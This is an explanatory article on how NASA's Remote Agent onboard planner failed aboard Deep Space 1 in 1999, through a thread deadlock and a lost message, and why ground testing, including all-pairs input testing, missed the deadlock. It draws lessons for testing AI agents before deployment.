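# Failures of onboard autonomous planners and what they teach about testing AI agents before deployment

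## What is an onboard planner, and what does testing one involve?

An onboard planner is software on a spacecraft that turns goals into a timed plan of activities without waiting for ground controllers. NASA flew its first in May 1999, when the experimental program Remote Agent commanded the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of one week. Another ran on the satellite Earth Observing-1 for more than twelve years, according to *MEXEC* (Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, 2020), which describes a newer planner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The Perseverance rover on Mars has relied on one in its main operations since 5 October 2023, according to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024). The software on Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1 sometimes failed in flight in ways that long ground testing had not shown.

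### Why spacecraft plan for themselves

Most spacecraft run on command sequences, which are lists of commands with a time for each, either absolute or relative to the previous command. A team on the ground writes the sequence, checks it against the operating rules and sends it up. Troesch and colleagues point out that a sequence doesn't record why a command is there or why it comes when it does. Some sequences contain if-statements and loops, which help a little. When something happens that the writers did not provide for, the spacecraft usually enters safe mode, where it shuts down all but essential functions and waits for instructions. While it waits, it misses activities that it could have carried out safely.

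Spacecraft far from Earth lose time waiting for instructions. Pecheur makes the case for more autonomy in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, noting that a signal needs up to 20 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars and that none gets through while a spacecraft is behind a planet. Operators on the ground also do not know the exact conditions aboard. According to JPL's (2024) overview of the planner on the Perseverance Mars rover, activity durations and actual temperatures are hard to predict. Operators therefore overestimate what each activity will need and add a margin, which leaves time and energy unused. With the planner, the rover revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day, according to the conference abstract *Trusted AI on Mars*.

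Unlike a command, a goal specifies a result but not the steps to reach it. For the 1999 experiment, Remote Agent's operators stored just two standing goals: to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and to run the ion thruster for at most 12 hours.

### One goal, from request to command

Deep Space 1 worked out its orbit by photographing asteroids whose positions astronomers already knew. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) follows this goal through the whole system.

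The planner starts from the goals for the next few days and a description of the spacecraft's expected state. Its stored description of the spacecraft links orbit determination to pictures of asteroids, so it queries the navigation software for suitable targets. The camera must point at the asteroid, so if the spacecraft will be facing elsewhere, the planner adds a turn. The attitude control software, which manages the spacecraft's orientation, supplies the length of the turn. Pictures must not overlap with thrusting, and total power use must not exceed what the solar panels supply. If two activities conflict and no remaining choice resolves the conflict, the planner undoes an earlier choice and tries another, which is called backtracking. On Deep Space 1's 20 MHz processor, planning took 50 to 90 minutes and produced plans of 15 to 25 executable activities, linked by 90 to 134 constraints.

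The plan then passes to the executive, which carries it out by issuing commands and checking their effects. "Take navigation images" is still too coarse for the hardware, so the executive breaks it into individual snapshots and sends the commands one at a time, while checking that the camera stays on. The commands go to the flight software, conventional code that operates the devices in real time and returns sensor readings.

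A separate diagnosis module receives both the commands and the readings. After a command to switch the camera on, its model predicts that the switch sensor and the current sensor will both show that the camera is on. If they do not, the module searches for the most likely set of component states that explains the readings, such as a stuck switch or a broken sensor. It then returns the easiest repair to the executive, such as repeating the command or resetting the device. Plans contain some slack for repairs, so a task can survive one without a change to the plan. If every repair fails, the executive discards the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan that takes the fault into account.

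### The domain model and the engine

The planner's search code contains nothing specific to cameras or asteroids. Those facts sit in the domain model, the planner's explicit description of the spacecraft: its activities, states, resources and constraints. One entry in Remote Agent's model concerns thrusting with the ion drive. A standby period must come immediately before and after it, the spacecraft must hold one direction for its whole length, and it uses 2,416 watts. The engine is the general reasoning or execution code that uses a domain model and stays the same across missions. (The word has nothing to do with propulsion here.)

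In conventional control software, a programmer has to anticipate the combinations of events that may arise and write a response to each. Pecheur observes that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. A planner's engine instead derives its responses from the model, including responses to situations that nobody foresaw at design time.

The split matters for testing because a flaw in the search engine can affect every mission that reuses it, while a wrong entry in the model spoils plans on only one. Bernard and colleagues expected later missions to save money by reusing the engine and testing only the new model and the hints that guide the search through it. That saving depends on the engine already having been thoroughly tested.

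### Threads, race conditions and deadlocks

An executive has to do several things at once, such as keeping the camera on while it monitors a turn. Programmers handle this with threads, which are series of steps that run alongside each other. The processor may switch between threads at moments the programmer did not choose, and the resulting order of steps is called an interleaving.

A two-person office shows what can go wrong. Ben prints pages, and Ana proofreads them at a desk down the corridor. Ana looks in the tray and takes the page if there is one. If the tray is empty, she walks to her desk, listens for a bell, and comes back for the page when it rings. Ben puts a page in the tray, rings the bell once, and waits for the corrected page before he prints another. This may work for months. But if Ana finds the tray empty, and Ben delivers a page and rings while she is still in the corridor,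 she won't hear the bell. Although both have followed the rules, they will then wait forever, Ana for the bell and Ben for a correction to a page she has never seen.

That final state is a deadlock, in which two or more threads each wait for something only another of them can provide. It arises from a race condition, which means the outcome depends on which of two concurrent threads acts first. Here, it depends on whether Ana reaches her desk before Ben rings. The fix is a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads may not interrupt or enter while one thread is running it. In the office, this could be done with a single key that Ben needs in order to deliver or ring, and that Ana holds from when she looks in the tray until she is sitting within earshot of the bell.

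Ana's two steps (look, sit) and Ben's two (deliver, ring) can interleave in six orders, of which only one is fatal: look, deliver, ring, sit. If Ana's walk takes three seconds and Ben's page arrives at a random moment in the hour after she looks, the fatal order occurs about once in 1,200 pages, much less often than one time in six. It is a rare execution path, a sequence of states and events that a system seldom follows, so ordinary testing is unlikely to exercise it. Real programs can have many more such paths, since two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A missing critical section in Remote Agent's executive caused a deadlock of this general type in flight in 1999.

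### What a test consists of

To test a program, engineers choose an input, run the program on some platform and decide whether the result is right. They usually automate this with a test harness, a separate program that connects to the software's inputs and outputs and runs it repeatedly.

A planner's input includes much more than a list of goals. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) described that planner's input with 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the camera's health, the direction the spacecraft was pointing and the time it needed for a turn. Some settings represented off-nominal conditions, which are conditions outside the expected course of events, such as those after a fault.

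Platforms differ in testbed fidelity, which is how closely they match the deployed system in hardware, software, timing and behaviour. Higher-fidelity platforms are usually slower. On their lower-fidelity platforms, Remote Agent's developers used simple simulators that could skip quickly through simulated time, so a six-day scenario finished in less than an hour. The highest-fidelity testbeds, which contained spare flight hardware, ran no faster than the spacecraft itself, and the developers had to share them with the rest of the mission. A result from a low-fidelity platform applies to flight only to the extent that the two behave alike in the respects that matter. In the office example, the length of Ana's corridor is one such respect, but a tester who did not know about the race would have no reason to copy it exactly.

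The test oracle is the rule or program that decides whether a test run passed. For a fixed sequence, it can be a list of expected responses. A planner may have many correct answers to one request, so Smith and colleagues wrote requirements in formal logic and had a program check every plan against them. They kept the requirements separate from the domain model, since there is little point in validating a model against itself, and spacecraft engineers reviewed an English version of the requirements. The same program checked that the engine had obeyed the model by turning each constraint into a statement of the form "if the plan contains activity A, it also contains activity B, at the right time relative to A". Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a bad plan can pass if the requirements omit something.

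Coverage is the share of relevantly different inputs, states or interleavings that a test suite exercises. In the case of inputs, the usual idea is to sort them into classes that lead to similar behaviour and to try at least one from each. Smith and colleagues knew of no way to draw up such classes for a planner, and relied on the intuition of an engineer familiar with the model. Interleavings need their own accounting, because trying more inputs does not ensure that the threads run in more orders. (Model checking, an automatic search through all reachable states of a finite model of a program, is one way to examine the orders directly.)

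### Why a planner is harder to test than a sequence

An onboard planner composes its command sequence in flight from whatever state the spacecraft is in, so controllers can't read the exact commands and rehearse them on a testbed beforehand, as they can with a fixed sequence. Missions saw such software as risky partly because it puts together new, untested sequences in response to unexpected situations, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999). On Deep Space 1, no human reviewed a plan between its generation and its execution.

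An onboard planner has too many possible inputs to test every combination. Smith and colleagues picked a handful of values for each of their 20 parameters, which gives about 30 billion combinations before removing the impossible ones. A full round of testing had 289 cases and took nearly six work-weeks. Running the cases took about half a day, and people spent the rest mainly on updating the cases after each software change and working out why a case had failed. With so few cases, the testers stayed close to the goals they expected to use in flight. They reported high confidence in the planner there and very little for other sets of goals. Testing a newer planner also took a long time. The test campaign for Perseverance's planner began in October 2021, two years before the rover started using it (JPL, 2025).

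A planner can fail by returning a wrong plan, such as one that schedules a photograph while the thruster is firing. It can also fail by returning no plan in time, a failure with no real counterpart in a fixed sequence. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so there will always be some inputs for which a valid plan exists but the search does not find it before the deadline. Bernard and colleagues encountered this problem late in their preparations, after the mission's managers had imposed new limits and the team had compressed a six-day scenario into two days. This removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to backtrack where it had previously found room. In some cases it kept "thrashing", making and undoing choices until its time ran out, although the software was working as designed. When this happens, the spacecraft can wait safely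 in its standby state, but it may miss a chance to photograph an asteroid.

The parts of an autonomous controller run concurrently and interact, so Pecheur notes that the same inputs can lead to different orders of execution. A controller that passes a test may therefore still fail when the same scenario occurs again.

### AI agents and harnesses

In current usage, an AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and coordinates several agents. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of "harness" in the literature, and some writers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that developers assemble before a run.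 "Harness" also keeps its older meaning from software testing, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the maker of the Claude models, separates the agent harness, which enables a model to act, from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records the runs and grades them. Any test of an agent tests the model and its agent harness together.

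## What went wrong aboard Deep Space 1 in May 1999?

Remote Agent had a three-week slot on Deep Space 1, starting 10 May 1999. On 6 May, a separate fault sent the spacecraft into safe mode. Nayak and colleagues report that the mission team spent about a week on the recovery and then took back the third week to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. That left only the week of 17 May. The experimenters had planned to build confidence with a 12-hour scenario first, in which Remote Agent's executive would carry out a plan sent from the ground, without onboard planning or the ion drive. To save time, the mission's managers agreed to skip it and go straight to the two-day scenario.

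### Monday: an unexpected search

At 11:04 am Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry (the data a spacecraft sends home) confirmed that the scenario had started. That evening, the mission's chief engineer noted in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman 1999) that the spacecraft was 120 million kilometres away and that a signal took just over 13 minutes to get there and back.

As the planner worked on its first plan, the experimenters soon saw it backtracking (undoing earlier choices) much more than it had on the ground the day before, according to Bernard and colleagues. They were watching a graph of search depth against the number of steps so far, on which a search with no backtracking appears as a straight diagonal line. The ground run, on 16 May, had used a testbed called the papabed, which had a flight processor and simulated devices, and the team believed the planning problem was the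 same.

Long backtracking can be a sign of thrashing, which had troubled the team that spring, but this time the planner returned a correct plan. The team later traced the difference to a file listing the asteroids to be photographed for navigation. The spacecraft's copy did not match the papabed's, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

Nayak and colleagues reasonably count the episode as a success, because the planner coped with a last-minute change of goals, though it was only one change. But two setups the team had thought practically identical differed in an input that mattered to the planner, and the team found out only because the search looked odd. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics. They reply that although the combination of pictures was new, tests had covered how the planner handled each picture,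 and that confidence in a complex behaviour can be built from confidence in its parts. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the thrashing in the spring had come from how activities fitted together, which tests of one picture at a time would not have shown.

The rest of Monday went well. The operations team simulated a fault that made the camera appear stuck on. Remote Agent tried several times to switch it off, then made a second plan that allowed for the camera's extra power use. It turned the spacecraft to each asteroid and took the pictures while out of contact with the ground. Then it turned the spacecraft to the thrust direction and started the ion drive. By that point it had met about 70% of its objectives.

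### Tuesday: the missing shutdown

Sometime early on Tuesday, while the ion drive was running, the executive stopped carrying out the plan. The first visible sign came at about 7 am, when Remote Agent failed to command the drive to shut down. The spacecraft was healthy, and telemetry showed that the rest of Remote Agent was still running.

Rayman explains that the engineers sent several commands to learn more about Remote Agent's state before doing anything that might change it, and some of the replies contained clues. A restart would have been simpler, but it would have erased the evidence.

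Remote Agent sent a telemetry packet for each significant event, including every message between its own modules and between them and the flight software. Bernard and colleagues could see at once from these packets that the executive had stopped in a way nobody had anticipated, rather than aborting the plan or merely failing to send one command. However, the meaning of many packets depended on earlier ones. One of the ground displays, originally a debugging tool, could not allow for missing packets and showed the plan's progress incorrectly during the experiment.

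Besides carrying out plans, the executive could accept individual low-level commands from the ground, and this function still worked. To learn more, the engineers used it to request a list of the running processes and what each was waiting for, according to Ron Garret, who had designed the executive's programming language and described the day much later to the podcaster Bell in *LISP in Space*. One process was waiting for something that should already have happened.

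JPL's press release, *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), gives the software more credit for finding the cause than the technical accounts do. It says that Remote Agent provided all the clues itself, and it quotes team member Nicola Muscettola as saying that the software listed possible reasons for the bug. The technical accounts describe people working out the cause from telemetry and from the replies to their commands.

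At 4:10 pm, once the team had its data, a command from the ground halted the experiment, according to a JPL status report published by SpaceDaily as *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely. All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft passed through a manager program in the ordinary flight software. To shut Remote Agent down, the manager cut off these messages and then stopped the process. The shutdown did not depend on a response from Remote Agent, so a deadlock inside Remote Agent could not block it. Nayak and colleagues write that this control did much to persuade the mission's managers that they could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

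When Remote Agent started the ion drive, it had also issued a back-up command to turn the drive off, and this command ended the thrusting.

By late afternoon, the team had traced the problem to a deadlock between two threads in the executive, which happened because the code for executing plans lacked a critical section.

### The faulty loop

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, includes the loop with its names changed for confidentiality. The published loop therefore doesn't reveal what the two threads were doing for each other, but it shows how they got stuck.

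One thread, A, waits for event 1 and signals event 2. The other, B, waits for event 2 and signals event 1. Each event has a counter that goes up by one whenever a thread signals the event. The signal also wakes any thread already waiting for that event, but it doesn't wake a thread that starts waiting later.

Thread A repeats four lines:

1. Compare the counter of event 1 with the value stored on the last round. If they differ, skip line 2.
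2. Wait until another thread signals event 1.
3. Store the counter's current value.
4. Signal event 2, then return to line 1.

The programmer evidently included line 1 to catch signals that arrive while thread A is busy. If B signals event 1 just as A is finishing line 4, no thread is waiting for the signal, but the counter still goes up. When A returns to line 1, the counter differs from A's stored value, so A continues without waiting.

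The precaution fails if B signals after A makes the comparison but before A starts waiting. The counter values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter of event 1 | Value stored by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the two values and finds no new event | Still working | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Is about to wait, but has not started | Signals event 1, which wakes nobody | 8 | 7 |
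| 3 | Starts to wait for event 1, whose signal has already gone | Finishes its round | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Waiting for event 1 | Starts to wait for event 2, which only A can signal | 8 | 7 |

After step 4, neither thread can move. The counter in memory is at 8 and the stored value is still 7, which shows that a signal was missed, but A will not compare them again until it wakes. Only B can wake A, and B is waiting for the signal that A sends in line 4. A and B are stuck in the same way as Ana and Ben in the office example.

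Havelund and colleagues write that the danger period begins at line 4 of the previous round. In their Java reconstruction of the loop, however, the fatal signal comes between the comparison and the wait. This narrower period must be right, because a signal before the comparison changes the counter in time for A to notice.

A critical section fixes this by preventing B from interrupting A while it executes lines 1 and 2. B's signal can then arrive either before the comparison, in which case A detects the changed counter and does not wait, or once A is waiting, in which case it wakes A as normal. The protection must end when A starts waiting, or B could never send the signal. Havelund and colleagues had recommended the same repair in 1997 for a similar error in another part of the executive.

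The gap lasts only for the moment between two consecutive operations, and the threads had run this code thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock.

### Garret's explanation

Garret, then named Erann Gat, has an explanation for how such a loop got into the executive. He had built the executive's language on top of Lisp, a general-purpose programming language, and had designed its structure to make race conditions and deadlocks impossible. He told Bell there was even a formal proof that it did. But the proof held only if programmers stuck to the language's own constructs. A programmer Garret had hired could not get the behaviour he needed from them, so he called a lower-level Lisp function, which bypassed the protection. Garret blames himself because he had never told the programmer clearly that this was off limits.

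This account is Garret's recollection, and the records from 1999 contradict parts of it. He recalls a round trip of an hour for each command, but Rayman's log gives about 13.5 minutes. He also recalls that the team freed the blocked thread by manually sending it an event, and that the scenario then continued. Nayak and colleagues, as well as Rayman, report that the team stopped the run on Tuesday and flew a different scenario on Friday. As for the proof, Havelund and colleagues describe the formal verification work on Remote Agent as feasibility studies and say that approval for flight relied on conventional testing.

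Garret's account of the bug itself is easier to believe, because he knew the language better than anyone and the story reflects badly on him. The published loop is also consistent with his account. It refers to the event counter as "esl::event-count" (ESL was Garret's language), and in Lisp a double colon gives a programmer access to names that a package does not offer for outside use. This is only a hint, because a double colon works for public names too.

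If Garret is right, the proof may have been sound. It covered only programs that followed the rules of the language, and one piece of the spacecraft's software broke those rules.

### A new scenario, but no patch

Once they understood the problem, the experimenters quickly wrote a patch. They also designed a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. It included ion thrusting, three simulated failures and two back-to-back plans. They prepared the scenario and tested it with the patch on the papabed overnight, in about ten hours, and presented their proposal to the mission's managers on Wednesday.

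The managers accepted the scenario and turned down the patch. Nayak and colleagues explain that the patch had not been tested enough to build confidence, and that experience on the ground suggested the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. In case it did, the team worked out and tested a procedure that would still achieve most of the objectives.

The project flew software with a known bug although a repair was available, a kind of choice it had been making for months. Since January 1999, a board of senior members had voted on every change to the code, and it had become steadily more reluctant to approve them. It rejected 18 of 66 requests overall, and 6 of the last 10. Each fix altered a system that had already been through several rounds of testing, and close to the flight there was no time to repeat them. The board often chose to fly the old code with a scenario that avoided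 the bug, rather than fly modified code with little evidence that it was sound as a whole.

The six-hour scenario gave new goals to unchanged software, whereas the patch would have changed the code that carries out every plan. A small timing mistake in that part of the program had just stopped the experiment. A night of clean tests would not have shown that the patch worked, because the unpatched code had also passed its tests.

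The new scenario also carried some risk, because the planner had proved sensitive to changes in its goals earlier that spring and this set of goals was only days old. Nayak and colleagues were not surprised that the patch was not used, but they found it remarkable that the managers accepted the new scenario so readily.

### Friday: a lost message

The second run began on the morning of Friday 21 May. Rayman reports that Remote Agent handled all three simulated failures correctly. It reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding. When a sensor gave a false reading, it identified the fault as being in the sensor rather than the device being measured. When a small thruster that helped control the spacecraft's orientation appeared to be stuck closed, it switched to a way of steering that did not need that thruster.

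The unplanned problem occurred during the ion drive's start-up, which takes a series of commands. Remote Agent waited for confirmation of each step before continuing. The drive carried out one of the preparatory commands correctly, but the confirmation never arrived, so Remote Agent's estimate of the drive's state was wrong. It stopped the start-up sequence, which was correct given the information it had, and continued with the rest of the plan.

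The telemetry again narrowed the problem quickly, this time to a single monitor message that either the flight software had not sent or Remote Agent had not received. Monitors are small programs that turn sensor readings into reports for Remote Agent. Bernard and colleagues place the loss somewhere between the flight software and the manager program that relayed its messages. They still did not know the cause when they reported on the experiment in February 2000.

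The team knew how to prevent the damage. If the monitors had repeated their values at regular intervals, the next repeat would have corrected the false estimate. Before the flight, the team had been aware that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages, but had judged a remedy to be outside the scope of the experiment. The deadlock, by contrast, took everyone by surprise. Both anomalies arose from a similar weakness, however. On Tuesday, a thread missed a signal that the other thread would not send again, and on Friday, Remote Agent missed a report that nothing in the design made the sender repeat.

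The false estimate did no harm. Remote Agent carried out every planned activity that day except thrusting, and it didn't need to thrust again to complete its objectives because it had already started the ion drive earlier in the week.

### The result, and what the participants made of it

Remote Agent ran for 29 hours on Monday and Tuesday and for six hours on Friday. The team reported that it had met 100% of its objectives, despite two unplanned failures. The 13 objectives that Nayak and colleagues list are all capabilities, such as generating a plan on board, recognising that a plan has failed, and finding a new plan after a failure. None required Remote Agent to complete a scenario without an unplanned stop.

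Rayman and Muscettola both thought the deadlock showed why new software needs a test in flight. The flight did expose the bug, on a mission meant to try out risky technology and with a disable command available. But the discovery depended on luck. If thread A had begun its wait a moment sooner that Tuesday, the run could have continued normally, and the flaw would have remained in a program that had flown successfully.

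Nayak and colleagues concluded that critical flight software needs research on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has certain properties. Bernard and colleagues specifically recommended a thorough formal check of the engines' logic, at a cost that many missions could share. Their own formal testing had concentrated on the domain models and exercised the engines only as a side effect, and the deadlock was in an engine. The evidence supports formal verification better than it supports flight tests, because verification does not depend on the right accident happening during the test.

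The team was also pleased with part of the recovery. Nayak told JPL that without onboard planning, a ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan. The week's events partly support his claim, since a new set of goals went from idea to flight in about three days, with most of the delay on the ground.

Garret (2012) is much gloomier in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, the summary of a talk at Google. He called the flight "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" and blamed it for NASA's failure to fly another autonomous mission. He is hardly a neutral judge of the politics, having left JPL for Google in 2000 after a development process he remembers as full of infighting. His claim that NASA flew no other autonomous mission is also true only in a narrow sense. Remote Agent did not fly again, and in 2012 no other interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous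 control, but by then a different onboard planner had been running for years on Earth Observing-1, in Earth orbit.

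## Why did ground testing miss the Deep Space 1 deadlock?

Remote Agent's executive deadlocked on 18 May 1999, although the deadlock had never occurred in ground testing. Over six months, four engineers working half-time had put Remote Agent through several thousand runs, and the developers had found many more problems while assembling the system.

### The campaign

The team had six kinds of ground platform. According to Bernard and colleagues, the team ran each test on the most available platform whose result was likely to hold on the better ones.

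| Platform | What it consisted of | Processor speed relative to flight | Ready | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Ordinary computers, the team's own simulators | 35 times | August 1997 | 269 planner tests, on each of six releases |
| Babybed | Commercial processor, the team's own simulators | 7 times | February 1998 | More than 300, on each of six releases |
| Radbed | Flight processor, the team's own simulators | Same | April 1998 | Shared the babybed's tests |
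| Papabed | Flight processor, the mission's simulators and flight software | Same | November 1998 | 10, once |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware | Same | March 1999 | 10, on each of two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Spare flight hardware | Same | April 1999 | 2, on the final release |

The team tested a wide range of faults and unusual goals only on the simplest platforms. It tested the likeliest faults on the papabed. On the two platforms with flight hardware, it ran little more than the scenarios it expected to fly. The team had little alternative, since ten tests on the hotbench took four weeks. It also had no efficient way to write new scenarios, so every system test had to start at the beginning of an existing scenario. To test a thruster failure during a turn, the engineers had to wait at least six hours for the first turn.

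The team got access to the better platforms late. After a reorganisation in 1997, the mission required the team to minimise its contact with the flight software developers. Remote Agent first ran with the real flight software in November 1998, and the team needed more than another month to get it to produce and execute a plan there. Moving to the flight software exposed new problems, and the team filed 91 problem reports between January and April 1999, when it had hoped to be nearly finished with changes.

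Multiplying the tests by the number of releases gives about 3,400 runs. That total counts scenarios and is a poor measure of how thoroughly the campaign tested the executive. Nearly half were Unix runs, which tested the planner alone and did not execute its plans, so the faulty loop could not fail in them. Only 32 of the formal runs, under 1%, used the real flight software.

Havelund and colleagues give a more relevant figure of over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight system testbed. It is more relevant because it at least measures how long the executive's threads ran with a chance to conflict.

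The team filed 580 problem reports between April 1997 and April 1999. The planner accounted for 233 of them, the executive for 100 and the diagnosis module for 85, with the rest spread over interfaces, simulators and the system as a whole. Most described bugs, but some asked for a change in behaviour or reminded somebody to check something.

The sources disagree on the number of bugs. Nayak and colleagues write that the team found and fixed over 800 in six months of testing on the babybed and radbed, while Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 in 18 months on the low-fidelity platforms. Nayak and colleagues mention that developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which could explain why their count exceeds the number of reports, but not why Havelund's figure is so much lower. Nayak's group did the testing, so its number probably deserves more weight, but we can't tell from either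 count how many bugs remained.

The most telling test was a full rehearsal of the two-day scenario, which the operations team ran shortly before the flight with Remote Agent on the hotbench. It revealed only minor shortcomings, but Remote Agent deadlocked within a day when it ran the same scenario in space.

### All-pairs testing

The testers had a systematic way to choose inputs for the planner. Suppose that a planner has just three inputs with two settings each. The camera is off or on, the spacecraft points at Earth or at an asteroid, and the next turn is short or long. That makes eight combinations. All-pairs testing requires only that every setting of each input occurs at least once with every setting of each other input, and four tests are enough for that:

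| Test | Camera | Pointing | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Earth | Short |
| 2 | Off | Asteroid | Long |
| 3 | On | Earth | Long |
| 4 | On | Asteroid | Short |

If the planner fails whenever the camera is on and the turn is long, test 3 reveals it. If the failure also requires the spacecraft to be pointing at an asteroid, the planner passes all four tests because no test combines those three settings.

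Some real faults occur only when two conditions are combined. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, but not when only one of these conditions was met.

The saving grows with the number of inputs, because a single test of 20 inputs covers 190 pairs. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a system with 20 inputs and ten settings for each. Testing every combination would take 10²⁰ tests, but one software tool could cover all the pairs in 180.

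Smith and colleagues generated 126 all-pairs cases to test Remote Agent's planner. Each differed from the expected flight scenario in several ways, so when one failed, it was hard to tell why. The testers therefore added 119 "all-values" cases, each of which changed a single setting of a scenario known to work. Another 22 cases tested the planner's interfaces. That makes 267, but Smith and colleagues give the total as 289, possibly because they counted the 22 interface cases twice.

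They also recorded which bugs the all-pairs and all-values cases found, and which came to light in the interface tests or by accident during development:

| Kind of planner bug | Found by all-pairs and all-values cases | Found in other ways | Share found by these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time (convergence) | 32 | 1 | 97% |
| Wrong plan (correctness) | 42 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 28 | 24 | 54% |
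| Engine | 27 | 30 | 47% |

The test cases found 88% of the known convergence and correctness bugs, but only about half of the known interface and engine bugs. The simpler all-values tests found 104 of the 129 bugs detected, and the all-pairs tests found the other 25. The percentages cover only bugs that were eventually found, since the total number is unknown.

The engine bugs in the table were in the planner's search code, whereas the deadlock was in the executive, but they are still informative about the testing method. Varying the planner's inputs was good for finding mistakes in its knowledge of the spacecraft but mediocre for finding mistakes in its code.

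The all-pairs tests missed a bug that depended on three quantities: the time the ion drive needed to start, the time until the next session of asteroid photography, and the length of the turn from the thrust direction to the first asteroid. The developers found it by luck while integrating the system. According to the *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report*, a single equation relating the three quantities would have identified the dangerous values, but tests that covered only pairs could not reliably detect them.

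Later evidence suggests that such bugs are a minority, though not a negligible one. Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. On this basis, the US standards institute NIST now recommends in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that testers cover all combinations of four to six inputs.

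Covering every combination of settings for any four of Remote Agent's planner inputs would have taken at least 1,800 test cases, before removing impossible ones, because the four inputs with the most settings had 10, 6, 6 and 5. The testers managed about ten cases per working day, and a new release arrived every six to eight weeks.

Even a campaign that thorough might have missed the deadlock. Kuhn and colleagues caution that their approach may work less well for real-time software and for programs whose behaviour depends on the order of events. The deadlock depended on order, and there is no sign that it needed a particular combination of inputs.

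Their data may also underrepresent timing faults. They were surprised that failures in released products were no harder to trigger than failures during development, since the easy bugs should have been gone by then. But only 109 of the 342 device recalls included enough information to work out the triggering conditions. Intermittent faults that depend on a program's timing are hard to describe in those terms, so they may be more common among the other 233 recalls.

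### Why the runs kept passing

Havelund and colleagues call thread scheduling during the tests "totally uncontrolled". A tester could choose the asteroids, break the camera and decide when a thruster should fail, but could not make one thread send its signal between the other thread's check for that signal and the start of its wait. Rerunning a scenario might change the order of steps a little, but only by accident.

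The testers had dealt with a similar difficulty in the planner, whose search makes some choices at random. They treated the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices, as one of their 20 parameters. They could reuse a seed to reproduce a search or change it to try a different one. They had no equivalent control over the executive's threads. This is the strongest explanation of the missed deadlock because it is enough by itself to account for clean runs on every platform and with every set of inputs, including the full rehearsal on flight hardware.

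The team also missed the deadlock partly because it concentrated its formal tests on the domain models. On the babybed and radbed, it tested the executive with cases written for the planner and the diagnosis module, plus 20 scenarios for the whole system. Bernard and colleagues defend this strategy as reasonable for code that has stayed the same for years and has worked with many models. But according to Havelund and colleagues, a programmer wrote the faulty loop after they had checked another part of the executive in the spring of 1997, so it was at most two years old, and it had been used on only one spacecraft.

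The problem reports could easily have reassured the team about its software engines. Bernard and colleagues write that fewer than 10% of the planner's reports concerned its engine, and that the last of these dated from September 1998. (Smith and colleagues list 57 engine bugs out of 193, or 30%, so the two groups must have classified them differently.) A low number of reports can mean that the code is sound or that few tests were designed to find faults in it.

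More tests of the same sort on the executive would probably have changed little, because they would still have left the scheduling to chance. A dedicated test of the signaling between the two threads, run many times with random delays, would have been more likely to find the deadlock. Nobody wrote one because the focus was on models.

Timing also differed between the ground and flight. The scheduler that switches between threads in Remote Agent's Lisp system originally relied on a frequent external wake-up call. This conflicted with the design of the spacecraft's flight software, so the team modified the scheduler to work with a less frequent call. Such a change shifts the moments at which one thread can interrupt another. The cheap platforms had faster processors, simulators that imitated the delays in the flight software's replies, and a clock that could jump over idle periods. The wait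 in the faulty loop is inside an instruction named "warp-safe", which suggests that the programmers had to take special care over waiting when the clock could jump.

The team trusted results from these platforms because Remote Agent communicated with the flight software through the same interfaces on all of them, with the same range of possible replies. Only the realism of the replies improved on better platforms. This was a good argument for the planner, which took in a problem and returned a plan with almost no dependence on real-time events, and the team checked it by repeating some of the Unix tests on the babybed. The argument was poor for the executive because the timing of a message could matter as much as its content.

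Havelund and colleagues believe the deadlock occurred in flight, after thousands of clean runs, because scheduling is sensitive to the operating system and to other running programs. They may be right, but the evidence is one event. The same executive ran for six hours on the same spacecraft that Friday without deadlocking. The deadlock could also have been equally rare on every platform and occurred first in space by chance. Better testbeds would have helped only if timing in flight really differed from timing on the ground and the testbeds reproduced that difference.

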